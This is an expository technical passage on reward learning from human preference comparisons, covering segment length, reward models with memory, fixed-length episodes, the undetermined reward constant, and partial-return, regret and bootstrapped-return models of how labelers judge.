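Knox and colleagues used the same number of labels for each segment length, which favours long segments because a labeler would have had to watch 20 times as much behaviour for 20-step segments as for single steps. Christiano and colleagues' finding that longer clips help more per clip but less per frame applies here too. Knox and colleagues also suspect a trade-off, since a longer segment covers more combinations of events but makes it harder to work out which of them mattered. Because a program supplied the labels, the experiment did not measure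 people's time or mistakes.

### Reward models with a memory

When the state doesn't record an earlier event, the reward model can retain information about it. Christiano and colleagues' Atari reward model already did this over a very short span, since its input was the last four frames instead of one. They suggested using a recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next, to make the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations in environments where the agent observes only part of the state.

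Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, developed this idea. ("Non-Markovian" means that the reward depends on more than the current state and action.) They write the return of a trajectory $\xi$ with $T$ steps as

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it at each step. Both $\delta$ and the reward $R$ have to be learned. The total is still a sum over steps, so training can in principle run for any length of time, but each reward can now depend on earlier steps.

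One of their tasks is much like the key and the chest. The agent has up to 100 steps to reach a treasure zone, which gives a reward only if the agent has already visited a key zone. The state contains only the agent's position. In another task, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The hardest is a version of a lunar landing game in which the craft has to stay on the landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

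Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a memory of two numbers. They also gave this memory to the agent as part of its state. The agent needs it because its position alone doesn't determine whether it should go to the key or the treasure next. They report that agents trained this way matched, and in some cases outperformed, agents with access to the true rewards and the hidden information.

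However, in these experiments a program labelled each complete trajectory with its exact return. When an agent picked up the key and reached the treasure, one label covered both events. Comparisons of 10-step segments could not have taught the network to connect events 40 steps apart, because no label would have covered both.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a reward model with a memory on people's comparisons. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and it can relate any part of a sequence to any other. Their model replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one:

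$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$. Here $H$ is the length of the segment. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment and reflects how much step $t$ influenced the comparison. In a maze task, the weights peaked when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. The agent trains on the rewards $\hat r_t$ without the weights.

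For the main experiments, the researchers compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second segments for each dataset, and the agents learned from recorded behaviour instead of exploring for themselves. In the results below, the maze and walking tasks are scored on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The scores for the robot arm are success rates in percent.

| Task | True reward | Single-step reward model | LSTM reward model | Preference Transformer |
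|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The maze results are weak evidence that people's judgments depend on history in a way that single-step models miss. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a program that compared segments by adding up single-step rewards, and Preference Transformer still scored 50.0 while the single-step model scored 26.3. The advantage therefore appears even when the labels don't depend on history. Kim and colleagues think reading history helps the model produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

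The hopping and walking tasks fit the idea better. The two models scored almost the same with the program's labels (80.1 and 79.6) and differed greatly only with human labels. But nearly all of that difference comes from the two datasets for the hopping robot, where results varied widely between training runs.

Kim and colleagues' most direct evidence that memory matters comes from teaching the hopping robot to do a double backflip. The robot can be in the same pose after one rotation as after two, so a reward model whose input is only the current step can't count rotations. The robot learned to rotate twice in each jump with Preference Transformer and 300 comparisons, but failed to learn this with a single-step reward model.

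A reward that depends on history also creates a problem for an agent that sees only the current state, as most of Kim and colleagues' agents did. When the researchers gave the agent the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input, the maze score fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They attribute the fall to the learning algorithm, whose settings had been tuned for agents without memory.

Preference Transformer's own memory is no longer than a segment, which is 100 steps. When the agent trains, the model calculates each reward from the last 100 steps. It can reward a robot for opening a chest with a key picked up 40 steps earlier. If the robot picked up the key 120 steps earlier, the model can take that into account only if the state records it.

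## Why are episodes given a fixed length?

The usual preference model needs the two segments in a pair to be equally long, but that length can be ten steps or a thousand. Comparing segments of equal length leaves the overall level of the reward unknown. This does no harm while every run lasts equally long, but it can ruin training if the agent can end a run early. Episodes are given a fixed length for this reason, and because the rule for ending an episode can reveal the goal.

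### A constant that comparisons can't reveal

Suppose a reward model adds the same constant $c$ to the reward of every step. A segment of $L$ steps then gains $cL$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two segments' sums, which becomes

$$(S_1+cL_1)-(S_2+cL_2)=(S_1-S_2)+c\,(L_1-L_2)$$

If the segments are equally long, the last term is zero, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the right value of $c$. In the building with two exits, labelers' mistakes on close calls gave the reward model some extra information. But Knox and colleagues point out that random errors don't help here, because $c$ doesn't affect the probabilities themselves.

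But the agent chooses between whole runs, and a run of $T$ steps gains $cT$. If all possible runs from a state have the same length, they all gain the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. If the agent can influence $T$, a positive $c$ favours long runs and a negative $c$ favours short ones.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the goal is six moves away, the direct route has a return of −6 and a ten-move detour has a return of −10, so the direct route is better. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1. The direct route then has a return of 6 and the detour 10, and an agent that never reaches the goal collects reward without limit, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. A labeler who goes by the rewards inside each segment would give the same answers in both cases, because any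 two three-step segments tie, at −3 each in the first case and +3 each in the second.

Discounting keeps the returns finite, but an agent can still earn more by wandering for ever than by taking the direct route. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of +1 per step, wandering for ever is worth 100 and the direct route is worth about 5.9.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, shows what this does to training. In one task, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is 1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program compared segments of equal length by their true reward, so every comparison was a tie. The reward model therefore learned nothing and kept its random initial values. Some training runs produced expert behaviour and others did no better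 than random moves, depending on those values.

### Fixed does not mean finite

Tasks that never end also avoid the problem. If a robot runs forever and its designers use a discount factor $\gamma$, adding $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, whatever the robot does. With $c=2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, every run gains 200. An endless run is therefore as safe as a run fixed at 1,000 steps, because the agent can't change the length of either.

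An episode that ends early can also be described as an endless one in which the agent enters an absorbing state, where it stays forever and gets a reward of 0 at every step. The problem is then that $c$ applies to the steps before the agent enters this state but not to those after.

Giving the episode a fixed length removes this difference. An agent that reaches the goal early stays there until the time is up, so labelers see clips of it standing at the goal. When they prefer those clips to clips of the agent still walking, the reward model learns that being at the goal is better. Any constant added to the reward applies equally to standing and walking, so it no longer affects the agent's choice.

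Training is slower with fixed-length episodes than with early endings because the agent spends time in situations where the outcome is already settled. For example, a robot that falls over in the first second and can't get up spends the rest of the episode on the floor.

### Endings that give away the goal

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason. They wanted to test learning from human preferences alone, and the end of an episode gives the agent extra information. For instance, if an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, an agent that gets a positive reward for every step will learn to stay upright without help from labelers.

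In the standard versions of the robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, an episode ended when certain measurements left a permitted range. They let these episodes continue and instead added a penalty for leaving the range to the task's reward. The agent couldn't see this penalty and had to learn it from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the endings of episodes from the agent. When a program supplied the labels, they also added a penalty for the end of an episode in every game except Pong.

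In two popular test problems, the end of an episode reveals much of what an algorithm needs to learn. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward makes balancing the pole the best policy. In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a mountain, and the episode ends when it gets there, so any constant negative reward makes reaching the top as fast as possible the best policy. In the documentation of imitation, an open-source library for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, the developers warn that an algorithm can solve these problems by learning only the sign of the reward. Success on them is therefore very weak evidence that an algorithm will succeed on tasks whose endings are less informative.

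Some algorithms don't even have to learn the sign because their formula supplies it. The developers' example comes from Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, who studied generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a network called a discriminator to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that look like the expert's. If $D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, a common choice of reward is

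$$r=-\ln(1-D)$$

This reward is never negative. Kostrikov and colleagues left the discriminator untrained, with $D=0.5$ at every step, so the agent earned $\ln 2\approx0.69$ per step whatever it did. On a simulated hopping robot whose episodes end when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. It did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

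The same formula fails when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues gave an agent 600 human demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for or pushing a block, and the agent completely failed to reproduce the behaviour. When every step gives a positive reward, an agent can get more total reward by looping near the expert's path than by finishing.

This bias can wrongly make one implementation of an algorithm look better than another. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL on their task with an optional ending. Two matched the expert when every step gave a reward of +1 and did worse than random when every step gave −1. The third showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who tried only one version of the task would have wrongly concluded that one implementation was better.

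Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the algorithms in their *imitation* library on robotics tasks with fixed-length episodes. For two of the five simulated robots, episodes never end early anyway. For the other three, including the hopping robot, they switched off the rule that ends an episode when the robot gets into a bad position.

The imitation library also enforces fixed-length episodes. According to its *Preference Comparisons* page, the program for learning from comparisons stops with an error if it detects trajectories of different lengths, unless the user overrides the check. The developers accept an override for studying the bias, for checking that the software runs, and for tasks where the ending reveals little of what the agent has to learn. Their example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube, where the episode ends if it falls over. They still ask researchers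 to disclose the ending rule.

The library doesn't support infinite horizons either, but for a different reason. The developers explain that many of the algorithms don't carry over easily and that much of the code for logging and calculating rewards assumes a finite run. The restriction to finite episodes therefore comes from the software, not from the mathematics of comparisons.

### When runs have to be able to end

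Some researchers keep variable-length episodes and choose a level for the reward in another way. Knox and colleagues list three methods from earlier work: shifting the rewards to an average of zero, squeezing them into a fixed range with a mathematical function, and penalising large values during fitting. Each method picks one value of $c$, with no guarantee that it is right. Knox and colleagues criticise the papers that use these methods for not discussing what the choice assumes about people's goals.

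Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for each move on a white road and −2 for each move on brick, and half the recorded moves are of each kind. The average reward is −1.5. Shifting the rewards so that they average zero turns them into +0.5 and −0.5, so the van can earn reward by driving up and down the white road instead of making deliveries. In an episode of fixed length, the same shift would be harmless.

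As what they call a stopgap, Knox and colleagues set the reward in the absorbing state to 0 and add segments that end early, filling the remaining steps with idle ones. Suppose one three-step segment reaches the goal on its last step and another reaches it on its first. With a reward of −1 per step, the sums are −3 and −1, and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the segment that arrives earlier is 0.88. With +1 per step, the sums are 3 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.12. A labeler's choice now provides evidence about the constant, because the segments contain different numbers of steps before the episode ends.

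Knox and colleagues tested the importance of these early-ending segments with 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The task was to steer a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid to a destination with a reward of 50, without hitting a sheep, which gave a reward of −50 and also ended the run. With all the comparisons, the standard model, which assumes that people judge by partial return, led to nearly optimal behaviour. When the researchers removed only the pairs that contained early-ending segments, its score fell to −12.7, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible.

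Hitting a sheep subtracts 50 from the score only once, so a score this low probably means that the van kept driving and lost points on every move. Random driving does better because it eventually hits something that ends the run. The result comes from one small grid, but the standard model also did worse without early-ending segments on 100 randomly generated grids, where a program supplied the labels.

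Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the stopgap has limits. It adds the assumption, absent from the labels, that people regard the time after the end as worth nothing. That may be wrong if finishing one delivery frees the van to start another, which makes an early finish worth more than the model assumes. They also note that their method amounts to a fixed horizon of infinite length, because every run continues for ever in the absorbing state.

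Kostrikov and colleagues mark this state with an extra input and let the discriminator learn its reward from the expert's demonstrations, instead of assuming that the state is worth 0. If the expert finishes quickly, being finished earns a high reward. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks on which it had failed before. However, imitation's developers object that this corrects the bias but still lets every algorithm exploit what the ending reveals about the task.

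A preference model in which people judge by regret can also recover the constant. In the grid with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0, while a step away has a regret of 2 because the agent wastes one move and needs another to get back. If every step earns +1 instead, entering the goal becomes the mistake. The two cases therefore produce different labels even for segments of equal length. In the delivery task, a model based on regret scored 0.999 without any early-ending segments, even though Knox and colleagues designed the task to make the best route hard for people to find.

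### Answers of different lengths

The same arithmetic applies to language models, which write answers of different lengths. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, but Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications treat the whole response as a single action, so a segment is only one step long. Adding a constant to the score of every response is then harmless, because short and long answers gain the same amount.

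Adding a constant to every token's reward, however, can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a 100-token answer has a total reward of 5 and a 300-token answer has a total of 4. Adding 0.01 per token changes the totals to 6 and 7, so the longer answer now scores higher. Subtracting 0.01 per token changes them to 4 and 1, which increases the shorter answer's lead from 1 to 3.

Comparisons of complete answers can reveal this constant because the answers usually differ in length, so the term $c(L_1-L_2)$ doesn't cancel. In the example, adding 0.01 per token reverses the predicted preference, so labels that favour the short answer are evidence against that constant. If labelers compared only excerpts of equal length, the constant would again be undetermined. Shifting correctly learned per-token rewards to an average of zero would also change how long the model's answers are. Even a constant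 added to each response can change the model's behaviour if the model can affect how many responses a conversation contains, since it could then get more reward by prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

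## What do people judge when a segment ends before the outcome?

When a segment stops before the outcome, a labeler can judge only what the segment shows or also consider what is likely to happen next. The usual preference model adds up only the rewards inside the segment, which implies that people ignore the future. In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, people also took the future into account. If an algorithm doesn't allow for this, it may learn something other than a reward. Allowing for it creates another difficulty, because some labelers' expectations are wrong.

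### Three ways to score a segment

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out about to crash but gets away with a scrape. They suspect that most people prefer the second clip, although it is the only one that shows any damage.

Suppose a segment has $L$ steps and runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_L$. A labeler who ignores everything outside it judges by partial return:

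$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}r(s_t,a_t)$$

Marklund and Van Roy propose that labelers add an estimate $V$ of what the last state is worth. They call the result the bootstrapped return:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_L)$$

Knox and colleagues propose regret, which compares the same kind of sum with the best return that was available at the start:

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_L)\Big)$$

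Here $V^*$ is the value function of the best possible policy, and $V$ is the labeler's own estimate, which may be wrong. In each model, the probability that a labeler prefers one segment to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Depending on the model, labelers tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the higher bootstrapped return, or the lower regret.

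Suppose a scrape gives a reward of −5, a crash gives −100, and nothing else affects the reward. Suppose also that a scrape is the best result the second car can still achieve, and that the labeler estimates values correctly.

| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the last state | −100 | 0 |
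| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

If people judge by partial return, they choose the car heading for the wall with probability $1/(1+e^{-5})\approx0.993$. If they judge by bootstrapped return or regret, they almost always choose the escape.

Bootstrapped return and regret rank segments differently when one agent starts from a better position. Suppose each move earns a reward of −1, and two robots head straight for their goals, one from two moves away and the other from ten. Both have a regret of 0, so a labeler who judges by regret is indifferent. Their bootstrapped returns are −2 and −10, so a labeler who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the robot that started closer.

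The regret formula above works when every action has only one possible result. When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues instead add up how much expected return each action gives away:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision that turned out well. The prize raises the partial return but doesn't reduce this version of regret, which measures the quality of the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

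### When the scores agree

Suppose both segments start in the same state and run until the end of the task, and luck plays no part. The value of the first state is then the same for both, and the value of the last state is 0 because nothing follows. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the partial returns, the difference in regret is

$$\big(V^*(s_0)-S_2\big)-\big(V^*(s_0)-S_1\big)=S_1-S_2$$

This is the difference in partial return, so the two models predict the same choices. Bootstrapped return also predicts them, provided the labeler knows that nothing follows. So in a task without randomness where every run starts in the same place, people disagree with the partial return model only because the segments cut trajectories short. If the car clips started from the same position and ran until each car had crashed or stopped safely, labelers would see any crash instead of having to predict it.

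Showing complete runs isn't enough if they start in different states. A robot that starts next to its goal earns more reward than one that starts far away, even if both take the shortest route. Christiano and colleagues' clips started in different states, and they usually stopped in the middle of a game or task.

### Why regret can identify the best behaviour

A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons are enough to recover optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. If labelers compare all possible segments of a given length often enough, the top-ranked segments are exactly those with zero regret. The actions in these segments are the optimal ones in each state, so a policy that uses only these actions is optimal. Any reward function that explains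 all the labels must rank the same segments highest, so it leads to the same optimal policies.

The proof works for segments of any length, even a single step. It holds even if labelers make no random errors and we don't know what discount factor they have in mind. Partial return has no such guarantee, as the building with two exits and the undetermined constant showed.

Partial return can also fail when luck is involved. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option with reward 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a reward of $w$ or −10. The gamble is worth taking only if $w$ is more than 10. Error-free labelers who judge each outcome by its reward rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their labels whether the agent should gamble. Labelers who judge by regret rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option if $w$ is 11,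 and both below it if $w$ is 9.

Knox and colleagues tested this on small grids with squares where the agent had an equal chance of a high or a low reward. A program supplied 3,000 comparisons for each grid. The reward learned using regret led to nearly optimal behaviour on every grid, while the reward learned using partial return did so on none of the ten grids where the two possible rewards were 1,000 and −50.

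These results show how much people's choices would reveal if they judged by regret. They don't show that people judge this way.

### The delivery experiment

To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people to play their delivery game through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. To avoid technical terms such as "reward", they presented the game as a business in which the van earns and spends dollars. Participants learned the rules by playing practice games and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

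The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules, and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. Because the best route was hard to find, the game was a difficult test for the regret model, which assumes labelers recognise optimal behaviour.

Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and see which predicted people's choices better. In the table, a lower loss means a better prediction. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically gave to the choice people made.

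| Preference model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted combination | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. The weighted combination uses the same three quantities as regret (the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state) but fits their weights to the data. With the weight of partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first. The regret model sets these weights to 1 and −1, and the partial return model sets both to 0.

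People therefore weighted what was likely to follow a segment almost as heavily as what happened in it. They corrected for the starting position only about half as much as the regret model predicts, which is roughly midway between that model and bootstrapped return, where there is no such correction. Marklund and Van Roy see a similar tendency to look ahead in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, where the learned rewards also reflected rewards still to come.

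People probably look ahead less when they judge longer clips than they did in the delivery experiment. Its clips lasted only three steps, a small part of a trip across the grid, so most of the consequences came later. The participants had also just learned exactly what the van was supposed to achieve, and nearly two thirds of the original group were excluded.

The researchers then divided the comparisons into equal parts and learned a reward from each part. With about 180 comparisons or more, the regret and partial return models both always led to nearly optimal driving, though regret usually scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than partial return. On 100 other grids with the same rewards, partial return failed about twice as often as regret at two of the training set sizes, but the models performed similarly at several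 others.

Knox and colleagues also tested a version of bootstrapped return that used the best policy's values instead of labelers' own estimates. Regret did as well or better at every training set size. This doesn't settle which model is right when labelers hold false beliefs, because neither model, as tested, allowed for such beliefs.

Despite its advantage, regret is computationally demanding because calculating it requires the best policy for the reward still being learned, and that policy changes whenever the reward does. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again each time by estimating values from 70 policies prepared in advance. Their reward had only six components, and they acknowledge that choosing suitable policies may be difficult in complex tasks.

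### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people don't judge by partial return, it is surprising that algorithms which assume they do work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. They start from the optimal advantage, which is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

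The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. If people judge by regret, the probability that they prefer one segment to another is the logistic function of the difference between the segments' summed advantages. This is the usual Bradley-Terry formula with $A^*$ in place of the reward. An algorithm that fits this formula to people's choices will therefore learn the advantage, and its designers will mistake it for a reward.

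In the ideal case, this mistake does no harm. In the grid where every move has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards can get at most 0 in total, and only if it always moves towards the goal. It therefore learns the shortest route, as it would with the true reward. The same argument applies to any task, because every state has at least one action with an advantage of 0 and none with a positive advantage.

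The discount factor doesn't matter either. The labelers have already considered the long-term consequences, so an agent never has to accept a loss now for a gain later. It would choose the right actions even with a discount factor of 0 or a training horizon of a single step. This works only for consequences that labelers foresee correctly.

Knox and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error on 100 grids and found that the agents needed less experience when they learned from the advantage than from the true reward. This held for both the exact advantage and an estimate learned from 100,000 comparisons. An agent trained on the true reward may have to reach the goal many times before it learns which early moves were good, whereas an agent trained on the advantage gets that information immediately.

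Problems arise when the algorithm has too little data to learn the advantage exactly. The best action in a state may then have an estimated advantage slightly above or below 0, and these errors add up over many steps. Another problem is that comparisons of equally long segments don't determine what constant is added to the reward for every step. In the grid, adding 1.5 to every step would give a move towards the goal a reward of 1.5 and a move away a reward of −0.5. An agent that moves back and forth would gain 1 with each pair of moves, so it would never finish.

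The total reward for a loop, any path that returns to its starting state, therefore determines how the agent behaves. Without discounting, if at least one loop has a positive total, the agent can collect reward forever and avoids ending the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the task even when it would be better to continue.

To test this, Knox and colleagues did 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, with 10 to 1,000 comparisons in each run. They compared adding up the estimated advantage as a reward with taking the action that had the highest estimate in each state. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total for the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better, and in the other two both methods were nearly optimal. All the labels came from a program that judged by regret, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem would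 occur with people's choices.

One remedy is to include steps after the end of the task and set their reward to 0. This moved the estimates for the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way. Another is to shift the estimates in each state so that the best action gets exactly 0. In a test on 90 grids, this removed the difference between the two methods. But Knox and colleagues advise against the shift because it could change which policy is best if people actually judge by partial return.

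### When labelers are wrong about what comes next

The regret model assumes that labelers can recognise the best actions. Marklund and Van Roy object that this is often unrealistic, since one reason for building AI systems is to help with decisions that people can't make well. Someone who prefers one segment to another may have a different goal from the one the algorithm infers, or may be wrong about how the world works.

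They give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. A labeler wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer a segment in which the robot moves left. Suppose the algorithm has a correct model of the grid, which doesn't wrap around, and models the labeler as knowing this and judging by regret. It can then explain the choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. The robot would then go to the left edge and stay there.

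With bootstrapped return, the algorithm can use the same choices to learn both a reward $r$ for the labeler's goal and a value function $V$ for what the labeler expects to happen next. It can explain the preference by a high value at the left edge without inferring a reward there. It can tell the two functions apart because $r$ applies to every step, while $V$ applies only to the last state. If two segments end in the same state, $V$ cancels out and only the rewards can explain the choice.

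Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms:

1. The person's goals can be described by a reward for each state and action. Of two possible endless futures, the person prefers the one with the higher expected total reward, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
2. The person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that would begin with it. They imagine these futures using one policy and one set of rules for how the world responds, and neither has to be correct.

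Under these axioms, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ explains all the person's choices between segments. The reward in any such pair ranks endless futures as the person does. Comparisons of finite segments can therefore reveal goals for an infinite horizon, even if the person is wrong about what happens next.

The proof deals with infinite totals by subtracting the average reward per step in the imagined future, $\bar r$. What remains is finite, and the score of a segment becomes

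$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\bar r\big)+V(s_L)$$

Two labelers with the same goal but different beliefs may have different values of $\bar r$. The difference affects only a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of endless futures because they all have the same length.

The first axiom excludes goals that don't add up over steps, such as visiting every house exactly once when the state doesn't record the earlier visits. The second requires, among other things, that the effects of a segment eventually fade in the future the labeler imagines. A labeler who thinks a robot will stay broken forever after falling downstairs, but will otherwise keep working forever, violates this condition. The average reward would then differ between the two futures, so the gap between their totals would grow without limit, and no finite value for the last state could represent it. The theorem therefore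 doesn't cover some of the irreversible harms that a designer would most want labelers to prevent.

The second axiom also assumes that a labeler's beliefs don't change from one segment to the next. But someone who sees a robot hit a wall at the left edge might realise that the grid doesn't wrap around and judge the next pair differently. Marklund and Van Roy suggest allowing for such learning as an extension. Taken literally, the axiom excludes some people who judge by partial return, but adding an imaginary state with no further reward fixes this.

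To see how many comparisons the method needs, they simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Each compared pairs of three-step segments that ended in different states. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues' contractors made for an Atari game. Learning took longer when expectations about the future influenced the choices more, and was faster when both segments ended in the same state.

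Marklund and Van Roy also analyse what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong preference model. The table shows whether the algorithm would still learn a reward that matches the person's goals with unlimited comparisons. Where people judge by regret, the algorithm is assumed to know how the world really works.

| How people judge | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
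|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. A labeler who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the first, because its total is 1 and the second's is −0.5. If this pair appears often enough in the data, an algorithm that assumes partial return will learn that the first action has the higher reward, even if the labeler estimates the value of both states correctly.

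The safest choice in the table is to assume bootstrapped return, but that can't correct false beliefs if people judge by regret. People's judgments in the delivery experiment fell between the two models, so they may not fit either row. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would cover both bootstrapped return and the simpler form of regret. They did not test any of the models on people.

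Longer segments also reduce the effect of false beliefs, which Assmus and colleagues' error bound for SP3O scales by $\gamma^{L-1}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step segment leaves about 91% of the error, and a hundred-step segment leaves about 37%. At that discount factor, the labeler's guess therefore keeps nearly its full influence in clips as short as those in most experiments.

### What people believe about the agent

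What happens after a segment also depends on how well the agent will behave. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that steers imprecisely may fall off the cliff. A labeler who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road and could train the car to take it even though the car can't drive it safely.

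In this preference model, labelers judge each action by its advantage under the policy they expect the agent to follow, rather than under the best possible policy. The ideal belief about that policy is the one whose labels produce the best trained agent. With unlimited, error-free comparisons and an agent that can behave optimally, labelers should assume optimal behaviour. If the agent is more limited, they may do better by allowing for its limits.

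Dandekar and colleagues calculate how much a wrong belief can cost. If a labeler's estimate of the value of one action differs from the ideal estimate by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1 could lead to a loss of up to 100, because the agent might repeat the same bad choice many times. The result applies to single-step comparisons without random errors, and to an agent that follows all the preferences it learns.

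They tested the effect on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal that gave a reward of 200 and two cliff squares that each gave −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a program generated preferences based on an assumed rate of random moves. The agent learned a policy from these preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows the agent's average return.

| Random moves assumed by the labeler | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
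|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the labeler assumed it never moved at random. For the less reliable agents, the benefit of a correct belief was modest. With 30% random moves, the return was −3.70 with the correct belief and −4.07 when the labeler assumed a perfect agent, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. A somewhat wrong belief could also be worse than a very wrong one, as the last column shows.

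Dandekar and colleagues then studied whether such beliefs affect real labelers. They recruited 259 people online to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. First, one group watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed a faster manoeuvre that could go wrong if the car executed it badly, and the other showed a slower, safer one.

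After checks on attention and data quality, the analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident in. People who had seen a video of the car crashing preferred the safer clips more often than those who had seen it drive well ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, and the group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The experiment therefore shows that a video can change how people judge, but it provides little evidence about what they assume about an agent when they haven't seen a video.

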